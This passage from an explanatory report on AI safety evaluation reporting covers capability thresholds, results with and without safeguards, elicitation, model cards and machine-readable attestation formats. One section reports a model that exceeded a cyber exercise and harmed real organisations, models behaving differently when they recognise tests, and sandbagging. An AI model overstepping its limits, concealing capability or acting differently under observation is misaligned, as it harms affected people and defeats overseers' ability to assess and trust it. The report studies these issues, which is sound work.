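The same gap appeared in November, when Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with the verdict but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. In figures that Mowshowitz quotes from the card, graders estimated that reproducing the testers' plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In the two scenarios, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. But no plan scored above 3 out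 of 10 for feasibility, and the model made subtle errors of judgement throughout. The figures show that help from the model has grown, but not whether 20 or 50 days would have crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is closer to a number. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed it because the company had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, and because the model wasn't close to replacing its researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. According to Mowshowitz, who disputes the company's decision not to apply this threshold to Mythos 5.2, METR had by November estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate and the threshold may not measure quite the same thing. If they do, the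 main estimate is just below the threshold and the range extends well above it, which the words "not crossed" would conceal. METR wrote the opinion that appears in the Mythos 5.2 card before it finished this assessment, for which it had much more internal information.

Developers may be unable to name a decisive number because they haven't decided how much risk is too much. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the greatest risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. A hypothetical tolerance would be at most a one-in-a-million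 chance per year of an attack that kills over 1,000 people. A developer with such a figure could try to work out which test results would be unacceptable. The frameworks often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

The study is limited because it scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do, and because its criteria follow an earlier proposal by one of its co-authors. Low scores may also be normal in such a young field. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51% overall but only 28% on analysing and evaluating risk, so companies have little to copy from each other in that area. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, but a violation would be hard to prove in court if the threshold has no measurable condition.

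### Results with and without safeguards

The biology verdicts concern what a model can do without safeguards, but most buyers will use a version that has them. In the fictional test, the unsafe-answer rate was 2% with safeguards on and 30% with them off. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argued that developers should report both results because either alone can mislead. They found that companies rarely tested both versions and that published results were often too vague to inform policy.

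*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the point with four models already on the market. FAR.AI first measured how many questions about potentially dangerous chemistry each model answered correctly. It then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers | Compliance with dangerous requests |
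|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

If the limit on compliance were 20%, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro would all pass. But if somebody stole the models or found a way around their refusals, o1 could provide more dangerous knowledge than the other two. The knowledge scores alone wouldn't distinguish o1 from GPT-4o, which complied with half of the requests. Bowen and colleagues chose their limits arbitrarily and had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used harmless-looking questions instead. The example supports their argument for reporting two numbers, but it isn't a safety assessment of the four models.

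Anthropic has since made the distinction part of how it sells its models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. The two products share a model, so a verdict on that model could be right for only one of them.

A recent British test shows how several conditions can limit one result. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), these two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network, in every run they completed. The network had stronger security controls than an earlier range, and the institute hadn't deliberately left a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*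 (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. Even with so few runs, 12 successes out of 12 are strong evidence of a high success rate, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 74% to 100%.

That success rate applies only under the conditions of the test. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model extra access from the start. An OpenAI customer can't conclude that the public product would carry out such an attack, because its safeguards would be on. Nor can a company with its own security staff assume that an attack on its network would succeed as often. The result is more directly useful to a regulator who wants to know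 what the model could do if somebody removed its safeguards, although these runs don't show how much the extra access helped.

Recording the result as "solved" would also make it look the same as a much weaker one. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's earlier range, a small and weakly defended network. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The institute thought that a larger computing budget might have improved that result.

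### How hard the evaluator tried

A computing budget is one part of elicitation, and weak elicitation makes a failed test much less reassuring. In the first row of the invented example, 95% of models over the threshold passed the test, so a failure lowered the chance of the capability from 50% to 6%. If the evaluator withheld an important tool and only 60% of those models passed, a failure would lower the chance only to 33%.

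Stein-Perlman collected cases in which elicitation greatly changed a score. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored 0.21 with Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had scored 0.51 with the same model. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores weren't directly comparable. Stein-Perlman deliberately picked bad examples, so they show how large the effect can be but not how large it usually is.

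The score also depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. If a model completes a task one time in ten, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. An evaluator could therefore report either 10% or 65% for the same ability. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research, and about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow several attempts. The higher figure is more relevant when a user can easily recognise a successful attempt and discard the others, but it would overstate the danger of an attack in which the first failure raised the alarm.

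In the RNA test for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic applied its bars to runs with two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the units of text a model processes. It also tried a longer version with 24 hours, two million tokens and the graded reports of eight earlier attempts, and the model improved on every measure. Anthropic didn't compare these longer runs with the human scores because the human participants had no earlier attempts to learn from. This makes the comparison with people fairer, but the scores measured against the bars probably understate what a patient user could get from the model.

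### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In a cybersecurity challenge that the UK AI Security Institute ran in 2026, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. A record of whether it had retrieved the data would not have included those actions.

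The institute later replayed the scenario with newer Claude models and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). The newer models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

An evaluator can start to separate the two by splitting the runs according to whether the model mentions that it may be in a test. Suppose, in another invented example, that a model attacks in 15 of 100 runs. It mentions a possible test in 60 runs and attacks in three of them. It attacks in 12 of the other 40. The overall rate is 15%, but the rate when the model voices no suspicion is 30%, which may be a better guide to real use. The split is imperfect because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The runs in which it becomes suspicious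 may also differ in other ways, such as being less realistic.

A model that recognises a capability test might hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Stelling and colleagues give this as one reason why AI companies can't simply copy the risk management of older industries. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat better at acting covertly than its earlier models, but not by enough to change the company's assessment of the risk. One limitation of that assessment, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report*, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

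## What model cards and evaluation cards keep

Anthropic's cards for its Mythos models include pass thresholds, human scores and known weaknesses, which is enough detail for readers to question the verdicts. Most model cards contain much less. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 cards, points out that they also have no equivalent of peer review.

### The original proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes a model card with nine sections, so that people can compare models on fairness and ethics as well as performance. Four sections describe the model, its intended use, its training data and its test data. The others cover the metrics, the detailed results, ethical issues, caveats and advice, and "factors", which are the groups of people and the conditions that might affect how well a model works. The developer reports results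 for each factor separately and in combination. The suggested contents also include the model's decision thresholds and the uses for which it is unsuitable.

A card like this for the fictional safety test would probably keep both the overall rate of 2% and the 8% rate in the worst category. But the original model card was designed with simpler systems in mind. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) notes that its two example cards described a smile detector and a detector of toxic text. A smile detector does one job, while people use a chatbot for thousands of jobs and prompt it in many ways. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on how researchers report evaluations. It criticises the original model card for not requiring developers to link each result to a benchmark, a prompt and a metric, and for having no dedicated place for safety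 evaluations.

### What developers publish now

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, as of January 11, 2026. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so its developer has little control over how people use it. Of the 500 models, 498 (99.6%) had a model card and 425 (85.0%) had an explicit licence. Chae and colleagues found safety-specific fields for 376 (75.2%), but an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, for only 106 (21.2%).

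The 75.2% figure is weak evidence that the cards contain useful safety results. The researchers searched the cards for keywords in 12 categories of risk. The keywords for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers include any word that begins with "capabilit", and those for information security include "capabilities" and "availability". A card that mentions a model's "multilingual capabilities" would therefore count in both categories. This may be why 256 models appear to have documentation on CBRN dangers and only 183 on bias. The paper doesn't describe any other way of identifying safety fields, so the share of cards with a real safety section could be well below 75%.

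Counting keywords can't measure quality, even with a better list of keywords. "We did not test for cyber risks" contains the same keyword as a detailed report of a cyber test. A card with a page of standard warnings could also score higher than one with a short table of failure rates.

Chae and colleagues also found that safety sections often rely on broad warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", without naming a test protocol, an observed failure or the kinds of attack that weaken the safeguards. They don't count how many cards do this. These warnings apply to nearly any language model, so they can't help a buyer choose between two of them. Buyers also can't assume that popular models are better documented, because download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance keywords a card contained. The developer's identity mattered more.

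In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) rated each topic in 100 cards from Hugging Face as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Over 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics. About 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. The cards used 947 different section names, including 52 for evaluation, which makes it hard for a program to find the same information in each card.

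They then had three language models score the public documentation of 50 models, including system cards, technical reports and blog posts. Tests for deceptive behaviour were worth up to four points per model, and the 50 models lost 148 of the 200 available points, compared with 116 of 200 for child safety. A buyer who searched beyond the model card would still have found large gaps.

### Two proposals for better cards

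Chae and colleagues propose a safety card that records how a model responded to direct harmful requests, paraphrased requests, role-play, gradual escalation and jailbreak attempts. It also records the size of the test, who or what graded it, the most effective way around the safeguards, and anything the developer didn't test. These details would restore much of what a pass-or-fail flag omits. But Chae and colleagues make quantitative benchmarks optional, because they give priority to where a model's training data and behaviour came from. The card also has many tick boxes, such as "Refuses explicit self-harm instructions". These are themselves pass-or-fail flags, since a model that refuses 90% of such requests could get the same tick as one that refuses 99.9%.

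Dhar and colleagues propose an evaluation card, a short table that lists the benchmark, metric and prompting method for each result. It also has rows for safety tests and outside risk assessments. They filled in example cards using information that developers had published. Their card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, has 11 capability results, but every safety and outside-assessment entry reads "N.A". An ordinary model card could leave out these topics without the reader noticing. However, a reader can't tell from "N.A" whether nobody ran the test or the developer kept the result private. The difference could matter to a regulator deciding whether to ask for more evidence.

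### A shared record of test results

Both proposals depend on developers filling in a new form. Evaluation Cards, a separate project from EvalCards, instead collects published results and shows what is missing from them. Many of the results come from Every Eval Ever, a public database described in *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026). Each record covers one run of an evaluation and lists who ran it, the model, the settings, the metric and the score. An optional second file holds the individual prompts and answers.

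The format also specifies whether a lower score is better and whether the score is continuous, ordered or binary, so an evaluator can submit either a rate or just a pass. If two records conflict, the database keeps both. For example, LLaMA 65B, an older open-weight model, has scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, because the evaluators used different testing software. Someone who saw only one score would have no reason to question it.

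Individual answers can reveal faults that a score can't. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 tests on three models and compared the answers with the published ones. On one reasoning test, the published answers from the model Pythia were empty and scored zero. The rerun produced actual answers, which scored low but above zero. In a safety test that counts unsafe answers, empty answers would give the model a perfect result.

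The database can't supply details that nobody recorded, though. Averaged across its 31 source formats, only 23% of records include the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The same share include the maximum answer length, and 30% include the number of samples behind the score. Without the number of samples, a recipient can't calculate a confidence interval and so can't judge how close a pass was to a fail.

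### How Evaluation Cards trace and check a score

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. A typical leaderboard entry consists of a model, a benchmark name and a score. Evaluation Cards, released in June 2026, replaces the benchmark name with a path of up to five levels. This is the path for GPT-5's score of 0.994 on mathematics problems, beside a possible path for the fictional safety test.

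| Level | What it identifies | GPT-5 example | Fictional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH | Harmful-request tests |
| Composite | A named collection of benchmarks, if there is one | Artificial Analysis | None |
| Benchmark | One dataset and its scoring method | MATH-500 | The 500 requests |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics | The worst category, with 100 requests |
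| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy | Share of unsafe answers |

The split level can record the 8% rate in the worst category only if the evaluator publishes it. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, the research group behind the project leaves a cell empty if a developer hasn't published a score and never estimates the missing value.

The software then calculates four "signals":

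- **Reproducibility** shows whether a result includes the settings someone would need to rerun the test. In the June paper, these are the temperature and the maximum answer length. Tests of agents also need the testing software, the agent's plan and its limits. One missing setting is enough to flag the result.
- **Completeness** is the share of 28 fields that are filled in for a benchmark, such as its goals, scoring rules and known limitations. A field with two of its four parts filled in counts as half. If s(f) is the score for field f, completeness is Σ s(f) / 28, so every field has the same weight.
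- **Provenance** shows whether the developer, an outside party or both together produced a result, and whether anyone else has reported one. It also lists the risks associated with the benchmark.
- **Comparability** applies when a model has several scores on the same metric. The software flags them if (highest score − lowest score) / (width of the scale) is more than 0.05. It checks both for different setups used by one party and for different parties.

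The reproducibility check has since become stricter. EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* lists eight items: decoding settings such as temperature, reasoning budget, output length, testing software, software version, context handling, test set and number of attempts. Some apply only to certain kinds of test. The list doesn't include whether the safeguards were on. The fictional evaluator could therefore supply every item for both runs. The software would then treat the 2% and 30% results as equally well documented, but a buyer still wouldn't know which one applied to the product on sale.

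The comparability signal would flag the 28-point gap between those two results, but the 5% rule doesn't suit tests in which failures are rare. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, 94.67% and 99.53%, are 4.86 points apart, just below the cutoff. The software therefore wouldn't flag the difference, even though Mythos 5.1 failed about eleven times as often.

The rule can also flag differences that are due only to chance. If two evaluators each send 100 requests to a model with a true unsafe-answer rate of 8%, their results will differ by more than five percentage points about 15% of the time. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that they use one threshold for all metrics and ignore sampling variation. For safety tests, the numbers of failures and requests would be more useful than this flag.

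### What the audit found

Reuel and colleagues applied these checks to 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% of these lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For tests of agents, the plan and the limits were always missing.

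Developers' records of their own results were the least complete. In 180 cases, a developer and an outside evaluator both reported results for the same model and benchmark. The developers' records in these cases included none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' records included 16.6% of them on average.

Some of these details may have been lost when the results were collected, because many records come from leaderboards and converted files. A sampling temperature mentioned in the text of a developer's report may never reach the database. The EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart* describes every undisclosed detail as a claim "deliberately not made", but readers can't tell from an empty field whether the omission was deliberate.

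The median completeness of the benchmarks' documentation was 10.7%, the equivalent of three fields out of 28. The project takes most of its descriptive information from benchmark cards, which another tool generates from papers and online repositories. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had such a card. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% on completeness and the rest scored 11%. The median therefore seems to be low mainly because most benchmarks have no card in the system. Some of them may have thorough documentation elsewhere, but a buyer would have to find it.

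Independent confirmation was rare, as 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported scores on the same metric, the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%). This suggests that a single published score often depends heavily on who ran the test and how.

However, 181 groups is a small and probably unrepresentative sample. Only 7.2% of the model-benchmark pairs with several reporting parties had a difference above the threshold. The two percentages have different denominators, and many of the pairs in the second probably had no common metric to compare.

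Errors in matching names could also create false disagreements. When the researchers checked a sample of 200 model names and 200 benchmark names, the software had correctly identified 98.3% of the models but only 77.4% of the benchmarks. In one of the largest disagreements, Hugging Face reported that Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may not have tested the same model.

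The audit covers benchmarks of all kinds, so its overall figures aren't specific to safety. Results that came only from the developer were much rarer for safety benchmarks (0.8%) than for tests of agents (15.1%). The safety figure may be too low, because the database relies on contributions and on results its software can collect. It may not include safety tests developers describe only in their own system cards, such as the biology tests behind Anthropic's verdicts.

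### Short takeaways for busy readers

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed 12 people at nine organisations between February and April 2026, including company evaluators, government staff and a policy assistant in the European Union. Nearly all the technical evaluators wanted to know whether they could rerun a test, while all the policy interviewees wanted to know who had reported a result. The policy interviewees also wanted clear takeaways, because policy staff have little time to piece together technical details.

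The site therefore presents the same records in two reader modes. The research mode lists the missing settings and shows, for example, that scores differ by 0.07 between setups with different temperatures. The summary mode, which is the default, replaces the list with a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." For each benchmark, it also explains what the test measures, its main caveat and its intended use, so a policy reader gets a short answer that includes a warning a bare "passed" would omit.

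The summary mode can also lose important information, because it shows the median when a model has several results on one benchmark. If the two Llama 3.2 scores were the only ones, the summary would show about 41%, a score neither organisation reported. Readers have to switch to the research mode to see the number of results, their range and a confidence interval.

The interviewees liked the tool, and one described the time it saved as "huge". But the researchers recruited them through their own contacts, mostly in North America, and acknowledge that they may have missed critical views. They plan more systematic tests of how people use the site.

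### Whether readers will mistake completeness for rigour

Evaluation Cards doesn't give letter grades, pass marks or rankings by completeness. It aims to make reporting choices visible without enforcing a standard. It also says that whether a score is good enough depends on the law and the intended use. In the earlier deployer example, likewise, the acceptable rate of unsafe answers depended on how much harm each one caused.

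Their other reason is a concern about "safetywashing", or making a product look safer without making it safer. A developer might present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, even though the score measures only how much documentation exists. Reuel and colleagues say they can't fully prevent this.

The way they calculate completeness suggests the concern is justified. Suppose a developer writes a test of 20 easy requests that almost any model would refuse, and describes it in all 28 fields. The test scores 100%. A government institute runs a much harder test on biological weapons but keeps the questions and scoring rules secret for security reasons, so it fills in only ten fields and scores 36%. A buyer who chose the better-documented test would be relying on weaker evidence. Completeness scores for AI bills of materials, which list a model's components, can mislead in the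 same way if they only count completed fields.

MMLU-Pro is well documented, but its results are poorly reported. Its card fills in 26 of the 28 fields (93%), yet 4,975 of its 5,079 results (98%) lack at least one setting needed to rerun the test. A hurried reader could assume that the 93% applies to the scores, but it describes only how fully the benchmark is documented.

The site also displays something close to a grade. Each model's page has a "DOCUMENTED" badge near the top with a percentage, such as 36% for a model with the necessary settings for 14 of its 39 scores. The badge measures reproducibility, but readers could also take "documented" to mean complete. EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* advises developers to treat a low percentage as "a backlog, not a verdict" and gives them a checklist for raising it. If developers follow the checklist, recipients will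 benefit from the extra information. But a procurement office could require 80%, which would turn the percentage into a pass mark that the project never set.

A developer could also raise the percentage without making its results much easier to check. For the decoding item, the current rules accept any one of several settings, so a developer could publish one and leave out the temperature. Publishing the settings is also no harder for a weak test than for a rigorous one. The researchers didn't ask interview participants to judge a well-documented but poor evaluation, so the interviews don't show how often readers would mistake one for a rigorous test. Until someone tests this, it would be safer to list the missing items next to the percentage in both reader modes. A buyer could then see whether the gap was a software version number or the number of attempts the model had.

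## What machine-readable formats can record

A buyer who reads that a test's software version is missing can decide whether that matters, but an automated deployment check can act on the omission only if it is noted in a field the check is programmed to read. Most formats with such fields come from software security, where companies already exchange signed records of how they built and tested a program. These formats differ a lot in how much of a safety result they can record.

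A full record of the fictional 500-request test would include the 5% threshold, the 2% overall rate, the 8% rate in the worst category and the 30% rate with safeguards off.

### SLSA's verification summary

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a framework for protecting software from tampering during development. Its verification summary is a record that a named party, the verifier, checked a piece of software against a policy. SLSA allows two results, `PASSED` and `FAILED`. A verifier could put the fictional result into this format as follows:

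```json
{
  "verifier": { "id": "urn:example:laboratory" },
  "timeVerified": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
  "resourceUri": "urn:example:model-1.0",
  "policy": { "uri": "urn:example:unsafe-rate-below-5-percent" },
  "verificationResult": "PASSED",
  "verifiedLevels": []
}
```

This summary is more useful than a bare `safety_evaluation: PASSED`, because a recipient can see who reached the verdict, when, about which model and under which policy. But the verifier may not have run the evaluation. If a laboratory ran the 500 requests and a cloud company compared the laboratory's rate with 5%, the summary would list the cloud company as the verifier.

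The 5% itself is in the policy, and the format requires only a link to the policy. Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations* describes a tool called Macaron that copies the policy's text into the record, so a recipient can read the rule without following a link. Macaron also leaves the list of SLSA levels empty, which shows that the format can carry verdicts about requirements other than SLSA's.

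An optional field, `inputAttestations`, lists the evidence behind the verdict. Each entry has a digest (a fingerprint computed from a file's contents) and ideally an address where the recipient can find the file. A verifier that lists any evidence has to list all the attestations it used, so it can't list only the favourable ones. But the fictional evaluator didn't use the run with safeguards off to reach its verdict, so even a complete list would omit that run's 30% result.

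SLSA gives two reasons for keeping the summary so short. Users can delegate a complicated decision to a party they trust, without collecting every record about a program and its components. Producers may also need to keep some details confidential, such as the name of a supplier or the fact that a release fixes a flaw that isn't public yet.

Both reasons apply reasonably well to AI. Few buyers could judge a biology test themselves, and an evaluator may have to keep its questions secret. But delegation works only if the verifier's policy suits the recipient. The company in the earlier example whose unsafe answers cost 100 each needed a rate below 1%, so a correct verdict based on a 5% threshold would be little use to it. If the policy were also secret, the company couldn't find out that it needed a different threshold.

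The format has some room for detail, because verifiers may put their own values in `verifiedLevels` as long as the names don't begin with `SLSA_`. An evaluator could define bands, such as `UNSAFE_RATE_BELOW_1` and `UNSAFE_RATE_BELOW_5`, and report the best one the model reached. A few well-placed bands would keep much more information than a single threshold. But the recipient's software would have to know what each name meant, and the format doesn't come with a shared list of names for safety tests. SLSA has since added a field for the versions of the verifier's tools, but the result is still `PASSED` or `FAILED`.

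### in-toto's test results

SLSA's summary is contained in a wrapper that the in-toto project designed. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, the wrapper identifies the software by its digest and gives the type of claim, so that a program can determine which fields to expect. The claim itself, called the predicate, follows.

One of these types is for test results. It has in-toto fields for an overall result, the configuration, a link, and the names of the tests that passed, failed or produced a warning. There is no field for a rate. How much of the fictional result survives therefore depends on what the evaluator counts as one test:

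- If the whole evaluation is one test, the file contains one name in the list of passed tests.
- If each category is a test, the weak category appears in the list of failed tests, but its 8% doesn't.
- If each request is a test, 490 names are in one list and 10 in the other. A recipient can count them to recover the 2%, and the 8% too if the names include the category.

The last option keeps the most information, but existing software could mishandle it. Programmers usually expect every test to pass before a release, so a check written for them would block a model with ten failed requests, even though the fictional evaluator allows up to 24.

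A digest identifies only the model file. If the evaluator turned the safeguards off by removing filters that run outside the model, the 2% and 30% results would have the same digest, and only the configuration field could distinguish them. A customer who uses a model over the internet has no file to compute a digest from.

### SPDX's risk level, metrics and limitations

Version 3.0 of SPDX, a format for software bills of materials, has a set of fields for AI called the AI profile. One field, `safetyRiskAssessment`, can be `serious`, `high`, `medium` or `low`. SPDX's *SafetyRiskAssessmentType* defines these values only by rank, and `low` covers both low risk and no risk.

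The levels come from an EU method that helps authorities assess the safety of products in general. SPDX's *safetyRiskAssessment* warns that they differ from the categories of the EU AI Act. Buyers could easily miss the difference because the Act also has a "high-risk" category. The definitions don't explain how to turn a rate of unsafe answers into a level. One developer might enter `low` for the fictional model because its safeguards work fairly well, while a more cautious one might enter `high` because of the 30%, and neither could record the reason in the field.

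The profile can hold the rates themselves, in a list of names and values. In an example from SPDX, the name is `f1`, a common measure of a classifier's accuracy, and the value is 0.4669192. The entry has seven significant digits but no sample size, so a reader can't tell how many digits are meaningful. The fictional evaluator could add entries for 2%, 8% and 30%, and would have to explain in the names how they differ.

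SPDX has no dedicated field for the 5% pass mark for the whole model. The *metricDecisionThreshold* field, which could be mistaken for one, holds the cutoff used in calculating a metric, such as counting a prediction as positive when its probability is above 0.5. If an AI grader scored each answer from 0 to 1 and counted anything above 0.5 as unsafe, the 0.5 would go here. This cutoff is worth recording because changing it can greatly change the unsafe-answer rate.

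Caveats go into a free-text field for limitations. The field is optional and can appear only once, according to ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, which documents the profile. The evaluator could write both the 8% and the 30% there, and a person would understand them, but a simple deployment check couldn't interpret them.

A developer can also name a standard that the software complies with. SPDX's field for this, *standardCompliance*, is also free text and accepts unpublished standards, so a company could enter the name of an internal safety policy that no recipient has read.

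### CycloneDX's model card

CycloneDX is another format for bills of materials, from the software security foundation OWASP. It includes a machine-readable model card in which each performance metric has a type, a value, a slice (the part of the data it covers) and a confidence interval. In an example from CycloneDX, a text-to-speech model has a word error rate of 3.2% on general English, with an interval from 3.0% to 3.5%. The fictional results fit the same structure:

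```json
"performanceMetrics": [
  {
    "type": "Unsafe-answer rate, safeguards on",
    "value": "2%",
    "slice": "All 500 requests",
    "confidenceInterval": { "lowerBound": "1.1%", "upperBound": "3.6%" }
  },
  {
    "type": "Unsafe-answer rate, safeguards on",
    "value": "8%",
    "slice": "Weakest category, 100 requests",
    "confidenceInterval": { "lowerBound": "4.1%", "upperBound": "15.0%" }
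  },
  {
    "type": "Unsafe-answer rate, safeguards off",
    "value": "30%",
    "slice": "All 500 requests",
    "confidenceInterval": { "lowerBound": "26%", "upperBound": "34%" }
  }
]
```

With these few lines, all three companies in the original example could make a sensible decision. The card also has lists for technical limitations, performance trade-offs, intended users and ethical risks, where the evaluator could describe how it graded the answers.

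Most of this is still free text. The metric has no separate field for the number of requests, the state of the safeguards or the confidence level, so a recipient couldn't tell a 95% interval from a 90% one unless the evaluator wrote the level somewhere. If another developer called the same measurement a "harmful response rate", a program searching for "unsafe-answer rate" would miss it. Inconsistent section names cause the same problem in ordinary model cards.

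### CycloneDX's attestations

The model card has no field for a verdict. CycloneDX has a separate structure for that, called attestations. Attestations are meant to replace the paperwork that companies exchange to show compliance with security standards. CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to Attestations* explains how a company breaks a requirement down into claims, attaches evidence to each claim, and explains in writing how the evidence bears on the claim. There are separate fields for evidence against a claim and for the evidence's date, author and optional expiry date.

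An assessor then gives a conformance score from 0 to 1, with a rationale. If a standard requires all employees to complete security training and 70 of 100 have done so, the score is 0.7. The compact example in CycloneDX's *Attestations* also has fields for counter-claims, a second score for the assessor's confidence, and whether the assessor is a third party.

For the fictional test, the claim could be that the model gives unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of harmful requests. The evidence would be the 10 unsafe answers in 500. The weak category and the run with safeguards off could be the counter-evidence, and the reasoning would explain why the evaluator passed the model anyway. None of the other formats has a separate place for evidence against the verdict.

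The conformance score is harder to use, because it depends on the wording of the requirement:

| Requirement | Conformance score for the fictional model |
|---|---|
| The unsafe-answer rate is below 5% | 1 |
| The model answers every harmful request safely | 0.98, or 0 if the assessor allows only yes or no |
| The rate is below 5% in every category | 0 if the assessor allows only yes or no |

With safeguards off, the second requirement would give a score of 0.7, the same as the training example, although the two have nothing else in common. The guide permits both yes-or-no scores and proportions, so a buyer shouldn't compare two models' scores without reading the requirements. The confidence score is even harder to interpret, because the guide gives worked examples for conformance but not for confidence. A confidence score of 0.95 may be the assessor's impression, unrelated to a 95% confidence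 interval.

### What survives in each format

The next table assumes that the evaluator fills in every suitable field and adds no extensions. "Field" means the format has a dedicated place for the detail. "Text" means the evaluator has to put it in a name or description, and "link" means the recipient has to open another document.

| Detail | SLSA summary | in-toto test result | SPDX AI profile | CycloneDX model card | CycloneDX attestation |
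|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Field | Field | Text | Text | Field, as a score |
| Rule of 5% | Link | Link | Text | Text | Text of the requirement |
| 2% overall | Link | Link, or by counting names | Field | Field | Evidence |
| Interval of 1.1% to 3.6% | Link | Link | Text | Field | Evidence |
| 8% in the worst category | Link | Link, or by counting names | Field | Field | Counter-evidence |
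| 30% with safeguards off | Lost | Separate result | Field | Field | Counter-evidence |
| Who reached the verdict | Field | No field | No field | No field | Field |

The CycloneDX model card is best for recording the numbers, and the CycloneDX attestation is best for recording the argument about what they mean. Because both are part of the same format, an evaluator could publish them together and lose very little. SLSA's summary is the weakest on content, but its links could lead to a CycloneDX file if the verifier supplied one.

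### How an automated check reads a file

in-toto intends its attestations mainly for automated policy engines, programs that compare a record with a company's rules and allow or block an action. Sigstore's *In-Toto Attestations* describes one such tool, cosign, which accepts rules written in two specialised languages, CUE and Rego. Kubernetes, a system for running software on many servers, has a similar tool in Kyverno's *ImageValidatingPolicy*, which checks the signatures and attestations of packaged software.

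A check on the fictional model could work like this:

1. It computes the digest of the model file and collects the attestations with that digest.
2. It discards any without a valid signature from an accepted source. SLSA requires recipients to accept only specific pairs of signer and verifier, so a company that may sign for one verifier can't sign for another.
3. It confirms that the attestation is a verification summary and that the policy is the expected one.
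4. It reads `verificationResult` and releases the model if the value is `PASSED`. In every other case it blocks the release.

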